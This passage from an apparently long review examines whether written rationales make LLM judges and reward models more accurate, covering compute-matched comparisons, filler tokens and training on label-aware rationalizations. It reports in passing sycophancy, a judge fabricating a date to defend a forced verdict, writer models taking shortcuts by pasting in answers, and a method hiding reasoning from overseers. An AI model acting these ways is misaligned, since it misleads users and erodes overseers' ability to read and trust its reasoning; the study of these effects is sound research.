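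A verdict can also depend on a reason that is false. One of Devasier's claims was that Amy Coney Barrett was confirmed to the Supreme Court on October 26, 2020, which is correct. LLaDA, when forced to defend the opposite verdict, made up a different date, September 26. When it later read this justification, it rejected the claim.

Such errors do more harm when the verdict depends more on the reasons. The model trained with CRoS was the most sycophantic in the table. On all three tests of whether models decline questions they can't answer, it declined less often than the outcome-only model; on one test, the rates were 4.0% and 7.6%. Xiao Yu and colleagues suggest that the model produces some answer while reasoning and, because it has learned to rely on that reasoning, gives it as the final answer.

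## Do the gains come from the reasons or from extra computation and training?

Even when a verdict depends on the rationale, the reasons themselves may add little to the judge's accuracy. A judge that writes 500 tokens before its verdict does more computation than one that answers immediately. It can also write several rationales and take a vote among their verdicts, and it has usually had extra training, often on different data. In *Generative Reward Models*, the reasoning judge led the verdict-only judge by three points on RewardBench, but this lead almost disappeared when the reasoning judge gave only one judgment per pair.

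### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Researchers can attribute a gain to the reasons only if the judges they compare share a base model, training data and training method, and use the same amount of computation. Published comparisons rarely meet all four conditions. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports scores for scalar and generative reward models, but the scalar ones started from Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The researchers failed to train a generative model from that model, so they switched to a 49B Nemotron model that had already been trained to reason. A difference in scores could therefore come from the reasons or from the base model.

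The training method can matter a great deal even when no model writes reasons. *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025) compares scalar models trained on the same responses with the Bradley–Terry method, which learns from pairs, and with regression, which predicts a numerical rating. Regression did much better.

### Switching reasoning on and off

Some models can answer either immediately or after a stretch of reasoning, called thinking. Turning thinking on or off doesn't change the weights, so the base model and its training can't explain a difference in accuracy. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compares the two modes in three small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, judging every pair in both orders. It also tests other ways of helping the judge with thinking off. The table shows the 4B model's accuracy, with computation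 as a multiple of the plain judge's.

| Qwen3-4B judge | Chat | Harder chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thinking | 95.1% | 60.1% | 84.2% | 77.1% | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Vote over three verdicts | 96.1% | 61.7% | 84.5% | 77.8% | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 94.3% | 69.4% | 91.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Written rubric | 93.2% | 68.9% | 95.3% | 78.5% | 84.0% | 1.3 |
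| Reference answer from Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 95.1% | 70.3% | 90.0% | 85.7% | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Thinking | 96.1% | 78.8% | 87.7% | 96.1% | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Voting is a rough control for computation. It used more computation than thinking did but gained less than one point, while thinking gained more than ten, so the improvement doesn't come from just any extra computation. Unlike the three verdicts, however, the sentences of a rationale can build on one another, so the improvement could come from the reasons or only from having more steps in sequence.

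Thinking helped most on reasoning questions and harder chat. It hardly helped on ordinary chat, where the judge was already right 95% of the time. On safety, a rubric worked better. Judging whether a refusal is appropriate means applying a policy, and a judge can't work out the policy's details without being given them.

The average gain was about ten points at all three model sizes, but the smallest, 0.6-billion-parameter model still scored below 50% on harder chat and safety with thinking on. Jayarao and colleagues also report that the average score on a multilingual version of the benchmark rose from 75.57 to 84.45.

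*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) suggests that the benefit shrinks in larger models. Judges compared two responses to a question about an image on one criterion at a time, such as factual accuracy or clarity. The table shows their average accuracy on open-ended requests and on reasoning problems.

| Judge | Open-ended: thinking off | On | Reasoning: thinking off | On |
|---|---|---|---|---|
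| InternVL3.5-8B | 59.1% | 61.0% | 62.0% | 65.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.2% | 60.6% | 56.9% | 70.7% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.4% | 65.1% | 71.4% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.5% | 64.9% | 71.4% | 73.9% |

Both 8B judges improved on both kinds of task. Of the larger judges, only Qwen3-VL-32B improved, and only on reasoning problems. The reasoning figures come from 425 judgments, so differences of one or two points mean little.

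The smaller Qwen judge improved partly because it less often picked the same response on every criterion. On some reasoning problems, people preferred one response on one criterion and the other response on another. The judge's verdicts reflected such a conflict in 36% of these problems without thinking and in 83% with it.

Two details limit what the table can show about reasons. Only InternVL3.5 uses the same weights with thinking on and off. The Qwen judges are separate versions of a model, one with additional training in reasoning, which may be why the 8B version gained so much more. The prompt also asked every judge for a detailed justification before its verdict, whether thinking was on or off. The experiment therefore measures what long reasoning adds to a short justification, which seems to be little for the larger judges.

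The gains were smallest in law. *LEGALREWARDBENCH* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,331 pairs of responses to Chinese legal tasks, from recalling statutes to drafting indictments. Thinking raised accuracy by 0.7 points for Claude Opus 4.7, 0.6 for Gemini 3 Flash, 0.9 for Qwen3-14B and 1.7 for Qwen3-4B, and lowered it by 0.9 for Qwen3-8B. In a sample of this size, any one of these changes could be due to chance.

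Qwen3-4B appears in both experiments. Thinking raised its score by more than ten points on RewardBench but by less than two on legal pairs, so the task seems to matter at least as much as model size. On the legal pairs, the judges apparently lacked information more than time to reason. A reference answer raised the accuracy of the five judges tested by three to eight points. Having them write their own rubric first changed accuracy by about one point or less for four judges and lowered it by almost nine for the fifth, Kimi K2.5.

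### Scalar and generative judges with the same data

On/off tests, which compare a model's performance with and without reasoning, don't show how well the model would have done if developers had trained it to judge directly. In *Think-J*, Huang, He and colleagues (2025) tested this by training several kinds of judge from the same base models on the same preference data.

Think-J is a judge that writes its reasons and then a verdict. It was trained first on 707 difficult pairs with explanations by DeepSeek-R1, and then with reinforcement learning or a DPO-based method that checked only its verdicts. Its baselines included CLoud, which writes a critique and then computes a score from it, and SynRM, which adds critiques from a different model to a scalar reward model's input. In this experiment, the much larger DeepSeek-R1 wrote SynRM's critiques. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench.

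| Base model | Training data | Plain scalar | CLoud | SynRM | Think-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | HH-RLHF | 79.7% | 80.4% | 80.7% | 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | HelpSteer2 | 83.9% | 80.6% | 82.2% | 84.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HH-RLHF | 79.0% | 77.2% | 76.0% | 82.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | HelpSteer2 | 77.3% | 77.3% | 75.6% | 85.3% |

CLoud and SynRM each beat the plain scalar model in only one of the four settings, by one point or less. The researchers call this worse than expected and suggest that critiques may add noise to the score. CLoud's advantage had already shrunk when Yu and colleagues retrained it against a stronger scalar model, and here it scored about one point below the scalar model on average. SynRM's result is more surprising, because its critiques came from a far stronger model than the one computing the score.

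Think-J beat the scalar model in all four settings, but by only 0.2 and 1.4 points in the two that used Llama. Each Think-J score is also the better result from two training methods. For Llama on HelpSteer2, the other method scored 83.2%, slightly below the scalar model. All the judges trained on the 707 extra pairs, but a scalar model can learn only from the labels, while Think-J also learned from DeepSeek-R1's explanations. Its lead could therefore come partly from learning from a stronger model.

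That teaching mattered, because asking an untrained judge to reason first did not help. Llama's accuracy fell from 68.8% to 58.8%, and Qwen's barely changed. After fine-tuning on the 707 explanations, Llama reached 76.5% and Qwen 80.0%. Shorter explanations also worked better. DeepSeek-R1 writes a long chain of reasoning and then a summary of it, and *Think-J* kept only the summary. Llama's accuracy after reinforcement learning was 84.1% with the summaries and 78.7% with the full text. If the benefit came mainly from generating more tokens, the full text should have produced the higher accuracy.

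Reasons may also protect a judge from bad labels. The researchers divided HH-RLHF into four groups by estimated quality and trained judges on each. The scalar model matched or beat Think-J when it was trained on the two better groups, but its accuracy fell sharply on the two worse ones, sometimes below chance. This suggests that it had learned the mistakes in the labels. Think-J's accuracy remained fairly stable, perhaps because its reasons drew on the base model's existing knowledge of good answers.

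The legal benchmark provides another comparison, between scalar and generative judges trained on the same 39,000 legal pairs. The better judge depended on the base model. Starting from Qwen3-8B, the generative judge scored 79.0% and the scalar one 73.0%, but starting from Qwen2.5-7B, the scalar judge led, 72.6% to 70.8%. When trained on only 6,000 pairs, the same judges led by wider margins.

This is probably because Qwen3-8B, unlike Qwen2.5-7B, had already learned to reason at length. That would also explain why *HelpSteer3-Preference* had to switch to a reasoning model. Some of the apparent benefit of generative judging therefore comes from training the model received before it was trained to judge.

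### What RewardBench and RM-Bench reward

Most published comparisons just list models from different teams side by side. The table that Chen and colleagues use to assess STEP-GRM includes the scalar model ArmoRM and J1, a judge that Whitehouse and colleagues trained to reason. Both models have 8 billion parameters. ArmoRM scores higher on RewardBench (90.4% to 85.7%), but J1 scores higher on RM-Bench (73.4% to 67.7%).

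RewardBench and RM-Bench test different abilities. Many RewardBench pairs differ in ways that a judge can detect without checking the content. In its mathematics pairs, for example, the better solution often puts the final result in a box, while the worse one puts it after the heading "# Answer". A scalar model can learn that cue from its training data. RM-Bench varies style, so such cues help much less.

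ArmoRM's results by subject fit this explanation. It scored 97.3% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, but only 57.5% on RM-Bench's mathematics and 53.1% on its code, where guessing would give 50%. J1's results by subject aren't available for comparison.

Even so, the reversal doesn't show that reasons caused J1's advantage. J1 started from a newer version of Llama, and some of its training pairs contained a mathematics solution with a wrong final answer. Training on such pairs could itself teach a judge to look for errors. A scalar model can also do well with a newer base model and more data. The Qwen3-8B version of Skywork-Reward-V2, a scalar model, learned from about 20 million annotations. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scores 82.6% on RM-Bench, nine points above J1 and far above ArmoRM.

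Scores copied from different papers may not measure the same thing. Wu and colleagues list 59.7% for ArmoRM on JudgeBench and 42.0% for J1. But J1 gets credit only if its verdict is right with the two responses in either order, so guessing would score 25%, compared with 50% for a scalar model that scores each response separately.

### Reasoning only when the first verdict is uncertain

Wu and colleagues also trained a judge that can either give an immediate verdict or reason first, which allows a closer comparison. They started from Qwen3-8B and 20,000 preference pairs. In the first stage, the model learned to output A or B as its first token, which takes one forward pass, the same as a scalar score. In the second stage, they added the word "tie" to the end of the prompt as a signal to reason, and trained the reasoning with GRPO, rewarding correct verdicts.

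The finished judge gives an immediate verdict and reasons only if that verdict looks uncertain. It uses two measures of confidence. One is the margin

|P(A) − P(B)|

so probabilities of 0.55 and 0.40 give a margin of 0.15. The other falls when probability leaks to tokens other than A and B. The judge reasons if both measures are below their averages on training pairs that it judged correctly.

| Qwen3-8B judge | RewardBench | RM-Bench | JudgeBench | Average | Seconds per pair |
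|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate verdict | 87.5% | 80.3% | 65.1% | 77.6% | 0.1 |
| Always reasons | 91.9% | 88.2% | 72.4% | 84.2% | 26 |
| Reasons when uncertain | 92.0% | 87.9% | 73.0% | 84.3% | 19 |

Reasoning added 6.6 points on average, and the judge kept that full gain while generating 22.5% fewer tokens. The reduction was 39.1% on RewardBench but only 6.2% on JudgeBench, where few first verdicts were confident. Across the three benchmarks, the judge skipped reasoning on 38.9% of pairs and was wrong on about 4% of those.

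This experiment also gives some evidence on whether extra training explains the gains. The second stage, reinforcement learning, hardly changed the accuracy of the model's immediate verdicts, which went from 80.1% to 80.2% on RM-Bench, for example. If this stage had improved the model's judgment in general, those verdicts should have improved too. What the model learned from it helped only when the model wrote its reasoning.

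Training on immediate verdicts, however, improved the judge's reasoning. A judge that skipped this first stage and only learned to reason averaged 80.6%, about three points above the immediate verdicts, while the judge trained in both stages was almost seven points above them. About half of the apparent benefit of reasoning therefore depended on first training the model to judge without it.

On JudgeBench, reasoning corrected a wrong immediate verdict in 25.7% of cases but replaced a correct one with a wrong one in 18.1%. Wu and colleagues conclude that a perfect method of choosing between immediate and reasoned verdicts would reach 90.3% accuracy. That figure is probably too high, because some of the disagreement between the two comes from random sampling, which no method could predict.

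The overhead of reasoning depends on whether one measures operations or time. Jayarao and colleagues' 4B judge performed less than twice as many operations with thinking on, but Wu and colleagues' 8B judge took about 230 times as long. Time can increase more than operations because a model can read all of a prompt's tokens at once but has to write a rationale one token at a time.

### Comparisons at equal computation

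The time spent on reasons could instead be used to write more solutions. *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification* (Montgomery, Tan and colleagues, 2025) compared scalar and generative verifiers with the same total budget for writing and checking solutions. A 32B model wrote solutions to problems from AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. The scalar verifier had 1.5 billion parameters, and the generative one, Heimdall, had 32 billion.

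Writing 32 solutions took 2.0 × 10¹⁶ operations. Scoring them with the scalar verifier added 2%, while having Heimdall check each one once added about 155%. The computation needed to write 32 solutions and have Heimdall check each one twice is enough to write roughly 128 solutions and choose among them with the scalar verifier.

By itself, the scalar verifier was a poor guide. Choosing the highest-scoring of 32 solutions gave 60.8%, compared with 66.6% for a majority vote over their answers. Combining the two methods gave 69.1%. The combination gives each answer the value

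average score − 0.5 · ln N / (n + 1)

where N is the number of solutions and n is how many of them reached that answer. With 32 solutions, the penalty is 0.87 for an answer that only one solution reached and 0.11 for one that 15 reached, so a single confident mistake rarely wins.

At a budget of 10¹⁶ operations, this combination scored 2.5 points higher than Heimdall, which also took account of how many solutions agreed. Above about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ operations, Heimdall did better when it checked each solution twice. Montgomery and colleagues emphasize the scalar verifier's 15.3-point lead at a time limit of 13.8 minutes, but at 15.7 minutes the lead was 2.8 points. AIME has only 30 problems, so even a 15.3-point lead amounts to fewer than five problems.

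*When To Solve, When To Verify* (2025) also found that majority voting, which uses no verifier, beat generative reward models on small compute budgets but did worse than them on large ones. This held across model families, sizes and tasks.

These results show when written checks are worth the computation they take, but they don't isolate the effect of the reasons. The scalar verifier did better on small compute budgets because it left more computation for writing solutions, which makes it more likely that at least one is correct. It didn't need to judge individual solutions more accurately to do better. The two verifiers also differed in size and training. The tradeoff is also different for a reward model that scores a policy's responses during training, since computation saved on judging would go to more training instead of more solutions to choose from.

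### Meaningless tokens in place of reasons

The filler test separates reasons from computation more directly, by replacing the reasons with meaningless tokens such as a row of dots. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) explains that these tokens still give the model more computation. If a judge did as well with 500 dots as with a 500-token rationale, its accuracy would not come from the rationale's content.

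Recent models do gain from filler, such as dots. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) found improvements of up to 13 percentage points on synthetic reasoning tasks. *Reading Between the Dots* (2026) reports that accuracy rises with the amount of filler, then levels off and eventually falls. Transplanting the stored activations at the filler positions from one example into another showed that these positions held information specific to each example, so the model was using the dots to compute something about the problem. In earlier studies reviewed in *Meaningless Tokens, Meaningful Gains* (2025), models trained on data with filler in place of meaningful tokens could still solve the problems.

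Filler doesn't provide the same kind of computation as a rationale, though. *Think before you speak* (2023) explains that the model processes pause tokens, a kind of filler placed in the prompt, in parallel, so they add computation within each layer but no further steps in sequence. When a model writes a rationale, each new token goes through every layer and then becomes input for the next token. In a model with 32 layers, a 500-token rationale allows up to 500 × 32 = 16,000 steps in sequence, while 500 pause tokens allow only 32 before the answer begins.

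A filler test can therefore give a clear answer only if filler matches the rationale, which would show that the words are unnecessary. If the rationale does better, the cause could be its content or the longer sequence of steps. Voting left the same ambiguity in Jayarao and colleagues' experiment.

These filler experiments all use models that answer questions, and apparently no one has published a version for judges or reward models. A judge could be given a rationale about a different pair of responses, which would be meaningful but irrelevant, but this could mislead the judge, as mismatched rationales did in the DNA experiment. Filler of the same length, such as a row of dots, would avoid that problem because it contains no reasons that could favor the wrong response.

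## Do explanations written with the answer in view teach sound judgment?

If a judge always gets a pair of responses wrong, it has no correct rationales for that pair to learn from. Rationalization fills this gap by showing the model the correct answer and having it write a rationale that leads to it. STaR used this step on questions GPT-J had failed. But a model that has been shown the answer can justify it without having worked it out.

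Suppose annotators preferred response A because response B misstates a date. A model given only the verdict might find the mistake. Or it might write that A is clearer and more complete, which could be said of almost any response. Both explanations end in the correct verdict, but only the one about the date shows a judge how to reach it without the label.

### What makes a good training explanation

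A formula from statistics makes this difference precise. It treats the rationale as a latent variable, something that links the input to the label but that the data doesn't record. Let p be the student, the model in training, which has to write its rationale r without seeing the label y. Let q(r | x, y) be the probability that a writer who has seen the label produces r. As in STaR, the student's probability of giving the correct verdict, p(y | x), is the sum of p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) over all rationales. Multiplying and dividing each term by q(r | x, y) turns this sum into an average over the writer's rationales, written E_q:

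log p(y | x) = log E_q[ p(r | x) · p(y | x, r) / q(r | x, y) ]

The logarithm of an average is never smaller than the average of the logarithms, so

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q[log p(y | x, r)] − KL(q(r | x, y) ‖ p(r | x))

In *RationalRewards*, Haozhe Wang, Cong Wei and colleagues (2026) derive this bound for a reward model that judges generated images. The first term on the right is high when the writer's rationales lead the student to the label. The KL term penalizes rationales the student would be unlikely to write unaided. A good training rationale therefore has to do well on both terms. The two sides are equal when the writer produces each rationale in proportion to p(r | x) · p(y | x, r).

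The table applies this to the misstated date, with invented probabilities.

| Rationale | Student writes it unaided | Student then gives the correct verdict | Product | Ideal share | Share from a writer who mostly restates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B misstates a date | 0.04 | 0.9 | 0.036 | 97% | 10% |
| A is the better response | 0.001 | 1.0 | 0.001 | 3% | 90% |

The evidence-based rationale should get 36 times the weight of the one that restates the label. But a model that has seen the label may write the restatement most of the time, because it is easy and always fits. If these are the only two rationales that lead to the label, log p(y | x) is log 0.037, or −3.30. With the writer in the last column, the bound is −6.22, which guarantees only that the student gives the label a probability of at least 0.002, when the actual probability is 0.037.

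Checking whether a rationale leads to the label doesn't solve the problem, because a rationale that restates the label passes more reliably than one that gives evidence. Only the KL term penalizes the restatement.

The bound also doesn't measure whether a rationale is true. A student that habitually praises the more detailed response might write such praise with probability 0.2 and then reach the label with probability 0.7. The product is 0.14, almost four times the product for the sound rationale.

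### Writers that paste in the answer

*Latent Principle Discovery for Language Model Self-Improvement* (2025) traces training on latent rationales back to ELV, a 2020 method, and lists TRICE (2023) among its successors. TRICE stores one rationale for each training question, initially written by a model that may see the answer. Each time the question comes up again, the model being trained writes a new rationale without seeing the answer, which replaces the stored one if it is correct. TRICE therefore uses explanations written with the answer in view only as a fallback until the model can solve the question without them.

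*Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* explains that TRICE's developers chose this design after trying to train the writer as well. In that attempt, they weighted each correct rationale by p(r | x) / q(r | x, y), and the rationales sometimes shrank until they were empty. The ratio is a product over tokens, so it tends to fall as a rationale gets longer. If the student finds each token 2% less likely than the writer does, the ratio is 0.36 after 50 tokens and 0.02 after 200.

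Careful tuning sometimes prevented empty rationales, but then the writer model took a different shortcut. Having seen the correct answer, it reasoned almost exactly as the student would have, mistakes included, and then pasted that answer at the end. In one run, the KL divergence between writer and student was 0.61 for the reasoning and 42.5 for the final answer. This means the student would typically have given the reasoning about half the probability that the writer gave it, but the final answer less than a billionth of a billionth of the writer's probability.

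It isn't clear how much TRICE's fallback explanations contribute. The developers also tested a version that trained only on correct rationales written without the answer. That version scored higher than TRICE on GSM8K (77.9% versus 74.7%) but lower on the 27 tasks of BIG-Bench Hard (64.6% versus 72.8%). However, TRICE also differs from it by reusing old rationales and learning from incorrect ones.

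In *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, Xiangxin Zhou, Zichen Liu and colleagues (2025) used a separate writer model and tried to stop it from leaking the answer into its reasoning. They trained it on rationales that a reasoning model had written without the answer, giving more weight to those that more often led to a correct answer. They then gave the writer the answer to each training question and had it write eight solutions. The student trained on the highest-weighted solution together with the original example.

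With Qwen3-4B, this method averaged 55.7% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 51.4% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same examples. The average fell to 48.2% when the writer wasn't shown the answers, so showing them clearly helped. But the original examples came from strong reasoning models, so the writer had good reasoning to imitate.

The weights do little to penalize pasted answers. Xiangxin Zhou and colleagues averaged the ratio p / q over the tokens of each rationale to reduce noise, so in a rationale of 1,000 tokens, an ending as improbable as those in the TRICE experiment would lower the weight by only 4%. The method therefore relies mainly on the writer's training to prevent pasted answers.

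Some newer methods use similar bounds but move part of the reasoning out of the text. *Inference-Time Rethinking with Latent Thought Vectors for Math Reasoning* (2026) pairs a written rationale with a vector that the model refines as it works. *ReGuLaR* (2026) replaces the written steps with hidden states, so an overseer cannot read the model's reasons.

### Where knowing the answer helps

The clearest success comes from mathematics. Ruiyang Zhou, Shuozhe Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExPO*, argue that a useful training example must be likely under the current model and make the correct answer more probable. The bound has the same two requirements. Their method shows the model the answer, has it explain the solution, and trains it on the explanation alongside GRPO. These explanations matter most on hard problems, where every sampled solution may be wrong, leaving GRPO no correct solution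 to reinforce.

Qwen2.5-3B was trained on MATH, whose problems have five levels of difficulty. The table shows the share of test problems the model solved in at least one of several attempts.

| Training | Attempts | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 128 | 97% | 80% | 42% | 9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 91% | 77% | 39% | 2% |
| GRPO and expert solutions | 4 | 95% | 83% | 65% | 12% |
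| GRPO and the model's own explanations | 4 | 96% | 86% | 76% | 23% |

On the hardest problems, the model trained on its own explanations solved more in four attempts than the untrained model did in 128. It also did better than the model trained on expert solutions, probably because the model was much less likely to produce those solutions itself. When Ruiyang Zhou and colleagues made the same comparison with DPO, training on the model's own explanations gave better results in seven of eight tests. The exception was Llama 3.2 3B on MATH with fresh examples generated throughout training, where the model scored 53.6% with expert solutions and 50.2% with its own explanations.

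A model that knows the answer to a mathematics problem is 2/3 still has to find a calculation that gives 2/3, and most wrong calculations won't. Knowing the verdict doesn't constrain a judge's reasons in the same way, because a judge that knows response A won can find something to praise in almost any response.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling*, found that critiques written with the answer in view sometimes took shortcuts, especially on reasoning tasks. They were preparing training data for DeepSeek-GRM, and their models could hardly ever judge some of the examples correctly, so they also sampled judgments with the best response named in the prompt. They don't report how often the shortcuts occurred, but they cite the problem as a reason to continue with reinforcement learning, in which the judge writes without the hint.

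The kind of help the writer of an explanation gets also matters. A reference solution, like those used for Zhang and colleagues' mathematics verifiers, helps the writer locate the error, while a label gives only the verdict to defend.

### Judges trained on rationalizations

Mahan and colleagues tested rationalization by training a judge with the same fine-tuning objective as STaR-SFT, but on rationales from a model that had seen the labels. On held-out pairs from UltraFeedback and UltraInteract, this judge matched STaR-DPO and clearly beat STaR-SFT. But on RewardBench it scored below the untrained judge, whichever of the two datasets it had trained on, so the training had made it worse at judging unfamiliar responses.

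The proposed explanation is that the rationales don't match how the judge itself writes. The judge can learn to reproduce another model's rationales on pairs it has seen, but on new pairs it writes differently from the rationales it trained on. This corresponds to a low p(r | x) in the bound.

Another experiment varied the source of the rationales. Each judge started from Llama 3.1 8B and trained on UltraFeedback for three rounds of STaR-SFT. The source supplied the rationales for the first round, and the judge wrote its own for the other two. The last row shows a judge that trained only on GPT-4's rationales.

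| Source of rationales | UltraFeedback, by round | RewardBench, by round |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 68.6%, 67.7%, 67.4% | 77.3%, 77.6%, 77.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, then the judge | 70.5%, 70.1%, 69.6% | 77.1%, 68.8%, 63.4% |
| GPT-4, then the judge | 62.9%, 68.6%, 71.7% | 69.6%, 75.6%, 78.3% |
| GPT-4 only | 62.6% | 70.5% |

The GPT-4 results support the mismatch explanation. A judge trained only on GPT-4's rationales scored 70.5% on RewardBench, about seven points below the untrained judge. A judge trained first on GPT-4's rationales and then on its own scored 78.3%. GPT-4 apparently wrote its rationales without seeing the labels, since the researchers sampled its judgments and kept the correct ones. If so, the rationales could not have restated the labels, and the mismatch alone was enough to lower the score.

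The results for the 70B model are evidence against the mismatch explanation. Its rationales did not harm the judge in the first round, but the judge then lost almost 14 points on RewardBench over two rounds of training on its own writing. If the mismatch explanation were correct, those two rounds should have helped, as they did when the first-round rationales came from GPT-4. Each source was tested in only one run, so the decline could also be an accident of training.

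The mismatch explanation also doesn't account for why the rationalization judge did well on familiar data. The judge trained only on GPT-4's rationales did badly there too, at 62.6%, while the rationalization judge matched STaR-DPO's 73.9%.

This fits better with a rival explanation, that the rationales mostly restated the label. A judge that learns to open with "Response A is better overall" has to choose between A and B before it gives any evidence, so training on such rationales is much like training on verdicts alone. The verdict-only judge also did well on familiar pairs, but after training on UltraInteract it scored below the untrained judge on RewardBench's reasoning questions.

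But restating can't be the whole explanation either. After training on UltraFeedback, the verdict-only judge scored slightly above the untrained judge on RewardBench, while the rationalization judge scored below it. Both problems may have been present. To separate them, the same model would have to write rationales both with and without the label. STaR made a similar comparison on CommonsenseQA and found about the same accuracy either way, but it tested only familiar questions, with five options instead of two.

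Results from Con-J suggest that hints are less harmful when training contrasts two explanations. Ye and colleagues report that the model's accuracy fell when they left out the pairs of judgments written with opposite hints, and that its rationales became more accurate as its verdicts did. Both judgments in such a pair are likely to contain the same empty phrases, so DPO does little to reinforce them.

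### Follow-up questions

Two methods test each explanation before a model trains on it. *Self-Training Meets Consistency* (Lee, Sakaguchi and Bak, 2024) introduced the earlier one, CREST. For each multiple-choice question, the model writes 16 explanations without seeing the correct answer. It then rereads each explanation and judges, one option at a time, whether that option is correct.

Suppose a question has four options and a rationale leads the model to the correct one, B. CREST then uses follow-up questions to ask the model, given that rationale, whether each option is correct. If the rationale gives no reason to reject C, the model may say that C is also correct and so get only three of the four follow-up questions right. CREST fine-tunes the model on rationales that lead to the correct answer and to no more than a set number of wrong follow-up answers. It then applies DPO to pairs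 of rationales ranked by both tests.

The table shows accuracy on ReClor (logic questions from graduate school entrance exams), the harder part of ARC (school science) and CommonsenseQA. The baseline in the second row keeps every sampled rationale that leads to the correct answer.

| Llama 3 8B | ReClor | ARC | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| STaR | 58.6% | 78.0% | 76.2% |
| Many samples, answer check only | 64.4% | 80.7% | 78.5% |
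| Follow-up filter | 66.1% | 81.4% | 79.4% |
| CREST (filter and DPO) | 69.5% | 81.9% | 81.4% |
| Trained on labels alone | 77.4% | 80.8% | 80.2% |

The filter alone improved on the answer check by about one or two points, and DPO added up to three more. Sampling many unaided rationales also outperformed STaR, which uses rationalization, on all three datasets with both Llama and Gemma. Rationalization may matter less when a model gets enough attempts to find a correct rationale by itself, although the greater variety of samples could also explain the difference.

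Even with better rationales, CREST did worse than training on labels alone in four of the six comparisons. The gap on ReClor was eight points with Llama and twelve with Gemma.

Follow-up questions also wouldn't detect an explanation that just restates the answer. A rationale containing only "the answer is B" makes it easy to accept B and reject every other option, so it would get a perfect score. CREST avoids this problem mostly because the model that writes its rationales isn't given the answer.

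### Recovering reasons from preference labels

*RationalRewards* shows the answer to the model that writes the explanations. Its training data consists of 80,000 human preferences between generated or edited images, with no reasons given. A teacher model, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, receives each request, both images and the human preference. It compares the images on up to four aspects, such as visual quality and faithfulness to the request. For each aspect, it writes a justification, scores both images and names a winner.

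A consistency filter then gives the teacher its own rationale without the label and has it identify which image the rationale favors. The answer matches the label for about 72% of the rationales, and these stay in the data. An 8B student learns to write these rationales without seeing the label. The teacher also rescores each image separately, using the comparison as a guide, so that the student can learn to critique a single image too.

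Haozhe Wang and colleagues write that the filter rejects hallucinations, but its prompt contains only the user's request and the rationale, not the images. If the teacher invents distorted lettering in image B to justify a preference for A, the rationale still supports A, so it passes. A rationale can also pass because it names A the winner on every aspect. The filter acts on the first term of the bound, and a rationale that restates the label scores highest on that term.

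Training the student then reduces the KL term by making the student more likely to write whatever explanations passed, without selecting the ones it could have found from the images. The references in *R-Align* that Gemini wrote after seeing the label carry a similar risk, though *R-Align* uses them for grading instead of imitation.

The student's verdicts nonetheless improved greatly. The table gives its accuracy on two benchmarks, each divided into images generated from text and edited images.

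| Judge | MMRB2, generated | MMRB2, edited | GenAI-Bench, generated | GenAI-Bench, edited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B student | 59.4% | 61.7% | 55.1% | 50.1% |
| 32B teacher | 64.1% | 67.3% | 66.9% | 76.3% |
| 8B, taught without labels | 57.4% | 65.6% | 59.3% | 62.8% |
| 8B, *RationalRewards* | 64.2% | 70.3% | 69.8% | 80.1% |

The student matched or beat its teacher, which is four times its size. It also scored 5 to 17 points higher than the student that learned from the teacher's ordinary judgments. Haozhe Wang and colleagues attribute the gain to how they obtained the rationales. But the ordinary judgments contained no information from the human labels, so the student trained on them (third row) also learned the teacher's mistakes. A fairer control would train the same model on the labels alone, or on only those unaided judgments from the teacher that matched the labels. Without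 such a control, we can't rule out that the gain comes largely from the labels.

Using the critiques to improve images gives better evidence that they describe real faults. The student critiques an image and suggests a revised prompt, and the image generator tries again. On PICA-Bench, which tests whether edits obey physical laws, this raised the score of the editing model Flux.1 Kontext from 41.1 to 48.1. Rewriting the prompt without looking at an image raised it only to 45.3. For Qwen-Image-Edit, the score rose from 49.7 to 55.7 with critiques and to 51.0 with rewriting alone. Critiques that only restated an overall preference would probably have given the generator little to correct. The researchers didn't test critiques from the untrained student or the teacher this way, so we can't tell whether training on explanations written with the label in view made the critiques more useful.
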